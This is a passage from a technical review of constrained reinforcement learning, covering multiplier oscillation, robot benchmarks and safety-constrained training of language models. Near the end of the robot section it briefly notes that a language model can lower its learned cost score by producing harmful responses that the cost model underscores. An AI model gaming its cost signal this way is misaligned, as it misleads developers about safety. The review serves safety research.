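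The errors add up if nothing corrects them. After 16 steps of length 0.1, each tangent to the current contour of equal cost, the cost is 1.16. Covering the same distance in steps of length 0.01 takes 160 steps and leaves the cost at 1.016. Reducing the step size tenfold reduces each error a hundredfold but the total only tenfold. In this example, every error makes the cost higher, which is the unsafe direction. The same happens whenever the cost curves upwards in every direction, because such a function lies above its straight-line approximation.

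BSPG's second term keeps the error from growing indefinitely. With k = 1, a step size of 0.1, and a reward gradient whose component along the limit has length 1, the cost settles about 0.05 above the limit while the policy moves around the disc. At that level, the correction cancels the new error at each step. The violation disappears as the policy approaches the best point, where the movement along the limit stops. CPO instead measures the cost again at the next update and requires a step that is predicted to bring the cost back within the limit.

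Neither correction prevents the initial violation, but LB-SGD's step rule does, because it accounts for the second-order error in advance through the term Ms²/2. A projection method could also prevent the violation by keeping a margin of at least Ms²/2 before each step along the limit. In the disc example, M = 2, so a step of 0.1 would need a margin of 0.01. The developer would need a bound on the curvature, as for a safe barrier.

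### What each approach needs and promises

CPO and BSPG target the limit itself, so even a small estimation error can make the policy violate it. A barrier method targets a point inside the limit, with a margin of about η/λ*, so errors smaller than that margin need not cause a violation. Giving a projection method a stricter limit provides similar protection, with a similar loss of reward.

| Method | Starting policy | Information needed | Theoretical promise |
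|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier with ordinary steps (IPO) | Strictly feasible | Estimates of cost and gradients | Reward within η per constraint at the optimum of a convex problem, but no protection against unsafe steps |
| Barrier with safe steps (LB-SGD, ZO-LBPG) | Strictly feasible, with a known margin | Bounds on curvature and estimation error | Every policy in training is feasible with high probability, if nearly active constraints can improve together |
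| CPO | Any, with recovery steps if infeasible | Gradients and the local shape of the KL divergence | A bound on the violation after each exactly solved update, often very loose for long tasks |
| BSPG | Any | Exact gradients and an active limit | Cost converges to the limit, but policies can violate it on the way |

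## Experiments with simulated robots

The guarantees in the previous section depend on exact gradients, known bounds on curvature or a safe starting policy, which are rarely available when training a neural network. Researchers therefore also compare the methods in experiments, usually on simulated robots.

### The tasks and what counts as cost

Safety Gym, which OpenAI researchers released in 2019, is a set of navigation tasks in a physics simulator. The robots range from Point, which can only turn and drive forwards or backwards, to the four-legged Doggo with 12 joints. In a Goal task, the robot earns a little reward for moving towards a marked spot and much more for reaching it. A new goal then appears elsewhere, and the episode ends after 1,000 steps. In other tasks the robot presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in circles.

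The robot incurs cost when it touches a hazard. As Stooke and colleagues explain, hazards appear at random places in each episode, often on the way to the goal, and touching one does not necessarily slow the robot down. Without a cost limit, the robot has little reason to go around them. A name such as PointGoal1 gives the robot (Point), the task (Goal) and the difficulty level (1). Higher levels have more hazards or different kinds.

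Safety-Gymnasium, a suite from 2023, has similar navigation tasks and adds velocity tasks, in which walking robots such as Hopper and Ant earn reward for moving forward quickly and incur cost for exceeding a speed limit. In both kinds of task, cost adds up over an episode, and the cost limit applies to the average total. Many experiments set the cost limit to 25.

### The 2020 experiments

Stooke and colleagues added a learned multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that restricts how far each update changes the policy. With the plain multiplier, the cost oscillated, or overshot the limit and settled slowly, in most Safety Gym environments. In one run on DoggoButton1 with a cost limit of 200, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle out of phase.

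The main experiments varied K_I, which sets how fast the multiplier changes, over several orders of magnitude. The proportional gain K_P, which the theory predicts will damp the swings, was 0, 0.25 or 1. The experiments covered four tasks, with four runs per setting. The measure of safety was the sum of all violations during training.

On DoggoGoal2, raising K_I alone made the swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but it also lowered the final reward. With either proportional gain, most of the swings shrank to the level of the noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and the reward stayed fairly high while K_I was below 0.1. In that range, the proportional term also reduced total violations on all four tasks, but above it the fast integral term dominated.

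Stooke and colleagues then examined why a fast multiplier reduces reward. They tracked λ/(1 + λ), the share of each policy update that goes to lowering cost. On DoggoButton1, a plain multiplier with K_I = 0.1 made this share swing between its extremes, so training alternated between pursuing reward and cutting cost, much as it does under a hard switching rule. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, the share was fairly steady and the policy could improve its reward at every iteration. Adding a derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

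### A larger study with a different result

Spoor and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on four navigation and four velocity tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. For each task, they trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and used the results to pick the best fixed value for each of two cost limits. They then compared that value with a plain learned multiplier and a PID-controlled one. They ran every setting with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

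The table shows some of their results, averaged over the last 5% of training. Each cell gives the cost, with the reward in brackets.

| Task and cost limit | Best fixed multiplier | Plain learned multiplier | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | 8.5 (5.8) | 9.1 (6.6) | 27.5 (22.3) |
| PointGoal1, limit 25 | 25.5 (23.8) | 25.5 (22.8) | 30.8 (24.7) |
| PointButton1, limit 25 | 14.1 (3.8) | 26.7 (5.6) | 24.9 (5.4) |
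| Walker2d, limit 25 | 3.0 (2,669) | 22.6 (3,128) | 29.8 (3,132) |
| Ant, limit 25 | 0.5 (−2,602) | 27.8 (3,387) | 18.6 (3,332) |

Neither automatic method was consistently better. Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the plain multiplier had the highest reward among methods within the limit seven times, PID six times and the fixed multiplier twice. In the remaining case, PointGoal1 with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit. The plain multiplier's average cost exceeded the limit in four cases, by at most 11%. PID's exceeded it in seven, and on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10 it was almost three times the limit, so PID's high reward there is not evidence that it worked better.

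The sweep over fixed multipliers also shows that a hand-picked multiplier transfers poorly between tasks and cost limits. With a limit of 25, the best multiplier ranged from 0.73 on PointPush1 to 4.33 on PointButton1, even though the training code rescaled the cost gradient to match the reward gradient. On PointGoal1, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 raised the best multiplier from 2.31 to 4.67.

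### Whether the two studies disagree

Much of the difference probably comes from tuning. Spoor and colleagues tested a single PID setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, and they name this as a limitation. The multiplier started at 1. If it changes once per epoch of 20,000 steps, a run contains 1,750 updates. A steady violation of 17.5, which is what PID ended with on PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, then raises the multiplier by

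0.0001 × 17.5 × 1,750 ≈ 3.1.

That brings it to about 4.1 by the end of training, short of the best fixed value of 4.67. The proportional term contributes only about 0.002, so it provides practically no damping. By contrast, the plain multiplier, with a step size of 0.035, could cover the same distance in about five updates.

Results on the other navigation tasks fit this explanation. With a limit of 10, PID exceeded the limit on the three tasks whose best fixed multipliers (2.24, 4.67 and 7.95) were well above the starting value. It met the limit on PointCircle1, where the best fixed multiplier was 1.07. These runs in effect tested the slow multiplier of the driving example, which leaves the cost too high for a long time, so they provide little evidence about the strongly damped controller of 2020.

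The two studies also used different measures. An average over the end of training can hide swings around the limit, whereas a sum of violations counts every rise above the limit without subtracting for time below it. A method that damps oscillation should therefore do better on the sum than on the average.

Two later papers that used both kinds of multiplier as baselines support this reading. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PID spent less of training above the limit than the plain multiplier in seven of eight comparisons. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) reports that PID brought the cost back to the limit faster after a violation on seven of nine tasks.

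But damping did not guarantee a good final policy. In the experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, PID earned less reward than the plain multiplier on all four navigation tasks. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 25, PID had a cost of 25.1 and a reward of only 6.4, compared with a reward of 21.8 for the plain multiplier. On the same task and limit, Spoor and colleagues' PID runs earned a high reward but incurred too much cost. The runs also differed in length, but such a large contrast suggests that PID's results depend heavily on its settings.

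The 2020 finding that proportional control can damp the swings therefore still stands, but the newer results undermine the hope that PID control would be easy to tune and that the same settings would work across tasks.

### Scaling the correction to the slope of the cost

Even a well-damped multiplier applies the same weight whether the cost slope is steep or nearly flat. Constraint-sensitive policy optimization (CSPO) adjusts for the slope. To first order, the distance from the current policy to the limit is the violation divided by the length of the cost gradient. If the cost is 2 above the limit, the limit is 0.5 away where the slope is 4, but 4 away where the slope is 0.5.

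A quadratic penalty with a fixed weight does the opposite of what is needed. Its push is proportional to the violation times the slope, so it is eight times as strong in the steep case, where the policy has the least distance to cover. CSPO divides the penalty by the squared length of the cost gradient, so the correction covers a chosen share α of the estimated distance in both cases. The correction acts only during a violation and works alongside an ordinary learned multiplier, so it doesn't move the constrained optimum.

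Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. CSPO's average cost was within the limit on all nine tasks, while the plain multiplier exceeded it on four. On the four navigation tasks, CSPO also had the highest reward among the methods that met the limit, though some of its leads were small. On PointGoal1, for example, it earned 23.8, against 23.1 for APPO, the augmented Lagrangian method by Dai, Ji and colleagues. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, PID earned more than CSPO within the same limit, 2,798 against 2,008.

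The clearest gain was in recovery time, given here in epochs:

| Task | Plain multiplier | PID | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| CarButton1 | 11.8 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Hopper | 20.7 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Ant | 14.0 | 8.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 26.3 | 9.3 | 3.2 | 8.2 |

APPO, which uses a quadratic penalty without scaling by slope, achieves most of the improvement over the plain multiplier. This agrees with the theory that an immediate response to violations supplies the missing damping. Scaling by slope helps further on some tasks but slows recovery on others, because CSPO takes smaller steps where the cost is steep to avoid overshooting.

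Faster recovery did not always reduce the time spent above the limit. On Ant, CSPO and the plain multiplier both had about 122 violations. These must be counts of epochs, because 122 separate violations lasting 14 epochs each would not fit into a run of 500. CSPO therefore spent about as many epochs above the limit as the plain multiplier, but in shorter stretches. A policy that stays almost exactly at the limit would be expected to have frequent short violations, because sampling noise alone can push the measured cost over it.

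CSPO also needs some tuning. The main results use α = 0.85 for the velocity tasks and α = 0.3 for navigation. A rule that sets α from the size of the violation controlled cost about as well, but it did not consistently improve the reward. The scaling also depends on an accurate cost gradient, which Belouadah and colleagues warn can be noisy when costs are rare or change abruptly.

### Giving the multiplier a moving target

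At the start of training, the cost is often far above its limit. A learned multiplier accumulates this violation and can be much too high by the time the policy becomes safe. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues address this with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique from control engineering.

Their controller compares the cost with a reference curve instead of with the limit. The curve starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. For example, suppose the cost starts at 60 and is not changing, the limit is 25, and the curve tightens at a rate of 0.1. The target is then about 51 after 10 units of time, 32 after 30, and 26 after 50. The multiplier accumulates only the deviation from this curve, so a large initial violation does not build up into an excessive penalty.

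The second component is an observer, which uses recent costs to estimate how strongly everything other than the multiplier is pushing the cost up or down. The controller uses this estimate to offset that push. If the target is constant, the combined formula reduces to PID control with linked gains, so much of what is new is the moving target and a rule that sets the observer's speed from the measured costs.

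Zhang, Zhang and colleagues combined the controller with each of four reinforcement learning algorithms and tested the combinations on simulated cars. PPO and TRPO learn only from the current policy's experience, whereas DDPG and TD3 also reuse older experience. The table gives the percentage of training spent above the limit.

| Task | Algorithm | Plain multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
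| CarPush | PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| CarPush | TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| CarPush | DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| CarPush | TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| RacecarGoal | PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| RacecarGoal | TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| RacecarGoal | DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| RacecarGoal | TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC had the lowest figure in every row, but its advantage almost vanished for DDPG and TD3 on RacecarGoal. Even in its best result, the policy was above the limit for 29% of training. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but it would not be for a robot learning among people.

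In an ablation with PPO on RacecarGoal, removing either the moving target or the observer setting kept the controller above the limit for longer. The full controller was above the limit for 33% of training, compared with 65% without the moving target, 54% without the observer setting, and 79% for PID. The full controller's 33% is well below its 47% in the main comparison on the same task, which indicates how much such results vary between sets of runs.

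In tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, the method's performance depended considerably on its settings, although they present it as a way to avoid trial-and-error tuning. On RacecarGoal with PPO, changing one control gain from 0.01 to 1 increased the share of time above the limit from 20% to 70%. Changing how fast the target tightens varied that share between 33% and 63%. All of these settings beat the PID baseline, though a better-tuned PID controller might have narrowed the gap.

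On Swimmer, a velocity task, replacing PID with ADRC also reduced violations at the end of training. With TRPO, the violation rate fell from 38% to 12% and the reward rose from 28.7 to 36.3. With PPO, the violation rate fell from 28% to 14% at almost the same reward.

### A separate multiplier for every state

All the methods so far limit an average over whole episodes. A car can satisfy such a limit while driving dangerously at one junction. State-wise constraints instead require safety from every starting state, so each state needs its own multiplier. Since a robot can be in infinitely many states, researchers train a second neural network that takes a state and outputs its multiplier.

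*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways in which a multiplier network makes oscillation worse. First, neighbouring states share parameters, so raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in safe places nearby, and the policy becomes too cautious there. Second, the network trains on states that the current policy visits. Once the policy avoids a hazard, that hazard appears less often in the training data, and the network may lose the penalty that kept the policy away. The policy can then return to the hazard, and the cycle starts again.

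Their remedy has two parts. A quadratic penalty responds to violations at once, as in other augmented Lagrangian methods. The network also no longer takes a gradient step on the violation, because a step in its parameters can change the multipliers by very different amounts in different states. Instead, the method calculates a target for each sampled state,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x)),

where F(x) measures the violation that will follow from state x and ρ is the penalty weight. It then fits the network to these targets, as in ordinary supervised learning. With a multiplier of 0.5, a violation of 0.3 and ρ = 2, for example, the target is 1.1.

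One standard choice of F is the discounted number of future unsafe steps, which is zero for a safe state and never negative. No policy can then be strictly feasible, so Slater's condition fails and a finite correct multiplier may not exist. The multiplier's targets also can never fall. Other measures can be negative inside the safe region, which allows the multiplier to fall.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues proved that the multipliers converge under standard assumptions. They combined the method with soft actor-critic, another algorithm that reuses past experience, and found that it was safer, earned more reward and trained more stably than existing methods. APPO, which works well with a single multiplier, did little to reduce the oscillation of a multiplier network and often lowered performance. A method that works for one average constraint may therefore not work for a constraint on every state.

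### How barriers and boundary-seeking updates fared

Liu and colleagues originally tested IPO, the log-barrier method from the previous section, against CPO and a primal-dual method on three robot tasks, with ten seeds each. IPO achieved more reward than CPO with a lower constraint cost. On Point-Gather, where a robot collects apples and avoids bombs, the primal-dual method could reach a policy as good as IPO's, but its performance varied much more during training. On Point-Circle, the primal-dual method did worst, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a poor starting multiplier and step size. Part of IPO's advantage was therefore that its single barrier setting was easier to tune.

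A test with a looser limit shows how the barrier differs from a method that aims for the limit. Liu and colleagues let the Point-Gather robot hit an average of one bomb per episode, a limit that did not reduce the attainable reward. CPO's cost rose to about 1, whereas IPO's fell to about 0.25. Both earned nearly as much reward as their unconstrained counterparts, so CPO gained almost no reward from hitting more bombs.

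The randomly initialized policy in that test hit about 0.8 bombs per episode. This was feasible at the test's limit of 1, but it would have exceeded the main experiment's limit of 0.1, so the logarithm would have been undefined. Liu and colleagues describe no procedure for first reaching a feasible policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that needing to start from a feasible policy can cause trouble when policies are randomly initialized or cost estimates are noisy.

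IPO did much worse in the newer comparison by Belouadah and colleagues. Its average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on eight of nine tasks, reaching 30.4 on Humanoid and 34.7 on CarButton1, while the plain multiplier exceeded the limit on only four. On Hopper, IPO had a cost of 27.1 and a reward of 186, while CSPO had a cost of 7.1 and a reward of 1,692. These results show that adding a logarithm to the objective is not enough to keep a neural network within its limit. They do not test the safe step sizes of LB-SGD, since IPO takes ordinary gradient steps.

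The evidence for BSPG is much more limited. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests it only on PointGoal1, against CRPO and ESPO. BSPG earned the highest reward and kept its cost near the limit, while both baselines stayed well below it. This fits the theory that using the remaining margin can increase reward, but neither baseline uses a learned multiplier. Methods with learned multipliers can also come close to the limit on this task. In experiments by Belouadah and colleagues, APPO reached a cost of 24.3 and CSPO 23.7 with a limit of 25. Whether BSPG would beat them is unknown, and the BSPG paper includes a caution against drawing general conclusions from one task.

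### What simulated robots leave out

Simulators are well suited to studying the optimization itself because they record exactly when a robot touches a hazard or exceeds a speed limit. Errors in detecting unsafe behavior therefore cannot explain the violations above. The remaining possible causes are the training rule, its settings and the limited number of episodes in each estimate.

Simulation also takes little enough computation that runs can be repeated. Each run by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 core-hours on ordinary processors, and the results varied considerably between runs. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, the best fixed multiplier produced an average cost of 284 with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds. The average is well within the limit, but a developer who trained a single policy could easily have ended up with an unsafe one.

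Some of these findings should carry over to language models, because the multiplier follows the same update rule there and can lag in the same way. But RLHF has one-step episodes and a KL penalty, so there is no particular reason to expect gains tuned on robots to be right for text.

The largest difference between Safety Gym and language model training is how cost is measured. Safety Gym defines cost as contact with a hazard, so a policy that lowers the cost touches fewer hazards. A language model's cost usually comes from a learned cost model, whose score can fall because responses have become less harmful or because the policy has learned to produce harmful responses that the cost model scores too low. Experiments with an exact cost signal can't measure how often the second happens.

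## Language-model experiments with penalties and learned multipliers

An experiment on a language model can show whether training kept the cost model's score within its limit, but separate judgments are needed to show whether the responses became safer. There is also less direct evidence of oscillation in language models than in robots. Many papers cite the instability of learned multipliers as motivation, but few report observing it in a language model.

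### Safe RLHF over three rounds

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but often gives harmful answers. They improved it in three rounds. In each round, the current model generated responses and crowdworkers labelled them. The researchers trained new reward and cost models on the labels, then trained the language model with PPO. From the second round on, they also attacked the model themselves and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses.

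The cost model learned from comparisons of which response was more harmful and from labels of each response as safe or unsafe, which set the zero point of its scores. Under the training loss, a response with score C is harmful with probability 1/(1 + exp(−C)), which is 50% at a score of 0 and about 5% at −3. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

The multiplier followed the rule

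ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(J_C − d),

where a moving average of recent cost scores stood in for J_C. Because the rule takes gradient steps on ln λ, λ stays positive, but its speed depends on its size. With α = 0.04, the setting in the last two rounds, and a steady violation of 1, λ needs about 225 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1 but only 24 to climb from 1 to 10. A penalty that has shrunk during a long safe period is therefore slow to return, and a large one can quickly become excessive.

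The moving average reduces noise but adds delay. In the driving example from the theory sections, with a multiplier rate of 0.04, the swings die out if the multiplier responds to the current cost. They grow if it responds to an exponential moving average with a time constant above about 3.3 units, roughly a tenth of a cycle.

Dai and colleagues plotted the multiplier and a moving average of the cost for the first round. They explain that the multiplier was smaller when the model satisfied the limit, which avoided an unnecessary loss of helpfulness. They do not report oscillation, but the plot is weak evidence either way because a moving average hides fast fluctuations and the multiplier was updated most slowly in the first round (α = 0.01).

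On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers flagged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses as harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model after three rounds of training. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. These gains came from the whole procedure, including new prompts and labels in each round, so they do not measure the multiplier's contribution.

### Comparing the multiplier with fixed weights

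To isolate the multiplier's effect, Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of safety, and weights of 5 or more did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

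This result needs an explanation, because a fixed weight equal to the correct multiplier has the same optimum as the constrained problem. One possibility is that the best weight lay between the tested values. Another is that the two methods treated the KL penalty differently. Safe RLHF divides its objective by 1 + λ and splits the KL penalty between reward and cost, so it maximizes the average of

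(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)·KL.

Multiplying this objective by 1 + λ gives R − λC − (β/2)(1 + λ)·KL, which has the same optimum. With β = 0.1, as in all three rounds, raising λ from 1 to 9 raises the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.5, so a larger multiplier also pulls the model more strongly towards the reference model. If the fixed-weight runs kept the KL weight at 0.1, the two methods optimized different objectives at every penalty weight except 1.

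In this comparison, a coarse search over fixed weights did worse than one learned multiplier, but a well-chosen fixed weight might not have. In the larger robot study by Spoor and colleagues, which searched 25 weights per task, neither approach was consistently better.

Evidence about released models is limited. Dai and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of an approach in which developers must adjust the weights between reward and cost by hand. They also note that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and work by Anthropic describe using prompts from adversarial testing during RLHF, but this doesn't show how strongly the objective penalized harm. Changes in refusal rates between releases cannot show that a multiplier oscillated, because a developer may also have changed the data, the graders or the policy on what to refuse.

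### How normalization can distort the multipliers

PPO uses a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the model is expected to do. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used alternative, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes an advantage for each one. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely.

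Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that this normalization can interfere with learned multipliers. Suppose there are two costs. The obvious approach is to form the sum

S = λ_R·R − λ₁C₁ − λ₂C₂

for each response and then normalize S. Let σ_R, σ₁, σ₂ and σ_S be the standard deviations of the reward, the two costs and the sum within the group. Let Z_R, Z₁ and Z₂ be the reward and costs after each has been normalized separately. The advantage is then

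A = (λ_Rσ_R/σ_S)·Z_R − (λ₁σ₁/σ_S)·Z₁ − (λ₂σ₂/σ_S)·Z₂.

The brackets contain the weights that training actually applies. All of them depend on σ_S, which in turn depends on every multiplier.

For example, suppose the reward and the first cost each have a standard deviation of 2, the second cost has a standard deviation of 1, and the three are uncorrelated. If all multipliers are 1, then σ_S = 3. Doubling λ₁ raises σ_S to about 4.6 and changes the weights as follows:

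| Term | Weight with λ₁ = 1 | Weight with λ₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| First cost | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Second cost | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The weight on the first cost rises by only 31%, and the other two fall by a third, although nobody changed their multipliers.

Dividing by σ_S changes the length of each group's update but not its direction. Because σ_S differs between prompts, it does change the direction of the combined update across groups. The effect is strongest when only one term varies within a group. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward and differ only in the first cost, then σ_S = λ₁σ₁ and the advantage is −Z₁. The multiplier cancels, so a weight of 0.01 penalizes violations as strongly as a weight of 1.

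Constrained GRPO normalizes each term before adding them:

A = λ_R·Z_R − λ₁Z₁ − λ₂Z₂.

Each multiplier now has the intended effect on its own term. Girgis and colleagues also make the weights sum to 1, so raising one still lowers the others, but the groups no longer add further distortion.

As Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, the new update does not exactly follow the original Lagrangian. Their costs are 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If one response in a group of eight violates the constraint, its normalized cost is 2.65. If four do, each of the four has a normalized cost of 1. Rare violations therefore receive a larger penalty. The multiplier update still uses the actual rate of violations, so the limit still applies to that rate. However, the multiplier no longer measures how much reward a looser limit would bring.

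### Tests of Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues first used a small grid world in which an agent had to reach a goal, avoid lava and keep its battery charged. Lava contact and low battery each had a limit of 1%. When they normalized the sum, both violation rates fell close to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The weights that training applied were larger and noisier than the multipliers. Normalizing each term before summing let the agent get closer to the 1% limits, and results varied less between the five runs.

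A separate test with fixed weights is consistent with the cancellation described above. When the researchers normalized the sum of the terms, even a lava weight of 0.01 almost eliminated contact with lava. When they normalized each term separately, contact fell gradually as the weight rose.

In another experiment, a three-billion-parameter vision-language model was trained to plan driving routes. The constraints required it to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and follow the correct driving direction in 99% of cases. With a normalized sum, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the model still missed the target and kept increasing its progress along the route. With separate normalization, compliance improved within about 1,000 training steps. On real test scenes that were harder than ordinary driving, the model trained with separate normalization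 stayed on the drivable area 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the normalized sum. Both results were below the 99% target.

The third test used school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required correct answers in a valid format. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO, normalized sum | GRPO, terms normalized separately | PPO with learned multipliers |
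|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

For the largest model, normalizing the sum produced answers averaging 120 tokens, compared with 257 for separate normalization. Normalizing the sum had apparently given too much weight to brevity and too little to correctness. In the grid world, by contrast, the same method enforced the limits too strongly. Both outcomes are possible because the distortion depends on which terms vary most within each group.

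These experiments show a specific fault in how training applies the multipliers. Girgis and colleagues observed noisy weights and poorly enforced limits, but they do not describe constraint values repeatedly rising above and falling below a limit, and they did not test harmful text. PPO with learned multipliers was slightly more accurate on mathematics at the largest model size, so the results do not favour GRPO in general.

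### Optimistic updates with large step sizes

Li and colleagues tested their optimistic method on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. They left the PPO update for the language model unchanged and applied the optimistic correction only to ln λ, where it works much like the proportional term of a PID controller.

Li and colleagues deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilize ordinary training. The language model's learning rate was about five times the one Dai and colleagues used in their first round, and the multiplier's step size of 0.5 was more than 12 times the highest they used. The optimistic method produced a model that met the safety constraint with a competitive reward, while the ordinary method ended with worse safety scores. In a later evaluation, the optimistic method scored higher on both helpfulness and safety.

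This supports the theory that the correction makes training more tolerant of large steps, but it does not show that Safe RLHF is unstable at its usual settings. Li and colleagues observed persistent oscillation in their problem with two possible responses, whereas for the language-model test they reported poor final safety. They scored the responses with learned reward and cost models, so people might not agree with the higher safety score.

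### Primal-dual DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses without first training a reward model. It relies on the closed-form policy from the first section. If π_R is the best policy for reward R under a KL penalty of weight β, then β·log(π_R(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) equals the reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

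Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, extend this idea to a cost constraint. They first train a helpful model π_R with ordinary DPO. The best policy π for reward R − λC then satisfies

C(x, y) = (β/λ)·log(π_R(y|x)/π(y|x)) + a term that depends only on x.

The method substitutes this expression into the formula for how people choose the more harmful of two responses, then trains π to predict those choices. In effect, π makes each response less likely than it was under π_R by an amount that depends on its cost. With β = 0.1 and λ = 3, if one response's cost is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds relative to the other fall by a factor of e³, or about 20. The method trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three, which saves memory.

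The theoretical algorithm alternates between training the policy and updating the multiplier, then returns a policy drawn at random from the whole run. Du and colleagues tested two simpler versions. One keeps the multiplier λ fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained with λ = 2, measures its cost with a released cost model, and adjusts the multiplier during a short additional run.

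The additional run lasted only 20 steps. The multiplier rose while the cost was above its limit and fell once the cost was below it. A learned multiplier should behave this way, but an oscillation would also start this way, and a single rise and fall can't show whether later swings would have shrunk or grown.

The final results were also very sensitive to the limit:

| Cost limit | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
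|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.5 | −12.3 |
| 1.495 | −3.0 | −10.0 |
| 1.5 | −4.5 | −4.3 |
| 1.6 | −5.6 | 1.7 |

Helpfulness rose by 5.7 points when the limit was loosened from 1.495 to 1.5. If the trade-off is smooth, such a small change should hardly move the constrained optimum. The runs may have stopped before the multiplier settled, so that small differences during training had large effects on the final model. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the increase.

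Du and colleagues report that the additional run considerably improved the model trained with λ = 2. However, in another of their tables, the version with λ fixed at 3 scores 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness on the same test set with the same scoring models. Both scores are far better than those of the adaptive version at a limit of 1.495, the setting they chose for it, which is hard to reconcile with the reported benefit of adjusting the multiplier.

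### Finding the multiplier before training

The feedback loop arises because the policy and the multiplier change together. With a KL penalty, researchers can use the formula for the best policy to find the multiplier before training the policy. Xinmeng Huang and colleagues proposed this approach in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). Du and colleagues explain that the method learns the multiplier from responses the reference model generated in advance, which avoids training and evaluating a new policy for every candidate value.

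The calculation uses the dual function g(λ), the largest value of the Lagrangian for each multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives it as

g(λ) = β·E_x[log E_{y∼π_ref} exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y))/β)] + λd.

The averages involve only the reference model. The slope of g at λ is d minus the cost of the best policy for that λ. This cost never rises as λ increases, so a simple search can find the multiplier. The search tries a larger λ when the predicted cost is above the limit and a smaller one when it is below.

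In the earlier example, policy A has reward 10 and cost 3, policy B has reward 4 and cost 0, the limit is 1, and the reference policy chooses them equally often. With β = 0.1, the correct multiplier is about 2.023. A search between 0 and 4 starts at 2, which gives a cost of 1.5, then moves to 3, which gives a cost of almost zero. After ten halvings, the remaining interval is 0.004 wide. The multiplier doesn't overshoot because each trial uses the exact best policy, with no training in between.

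### When the network does not match the formula

Li and colleagues point out that a trained network may be unable to reach the distribution the formula describes. The network's cost can then differ from the predicted cost even if the multiplier is correct for the formula.

In the example, the best policy chooses A one third of the time, so its odds of A over B are 1 to 2, while the reference policy's odds are 1 to 1. If training stops halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, the odds are 1 to 1.41. The policy then chooses A 41% of the time and has a cost of 1.24, which is 24% above the limit. A one-shot method does not detect this because it sets the multiplier before training the network.

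Botong Zhang and colleagues developed an iterative version in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (2025). According to Li and colleagues, it trains the policy close to its optimum for a fixed multiplier, updates the multiplier and repeats. Such a method can correct the kind of error in the example because it measures the trained policy, but it needs a long training run for each new multiplier.

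The iterative method still cannot solve the policy step exactly, because training a network is a non-convex problem. According to Du and colleagues, its guarantees assume the Bradley–Terry model and Slater's condition. They also assume that the gap caused by the network's limitations is bounded and that the dual function is strongly convex, meaning that its slope changes at no less than some minimum rate. Strong convexity requires the responses to vary enough in cost. If the best policy for some multiplier gives only responses with the same cost, a small change in the multiplier does not affect the average cost.

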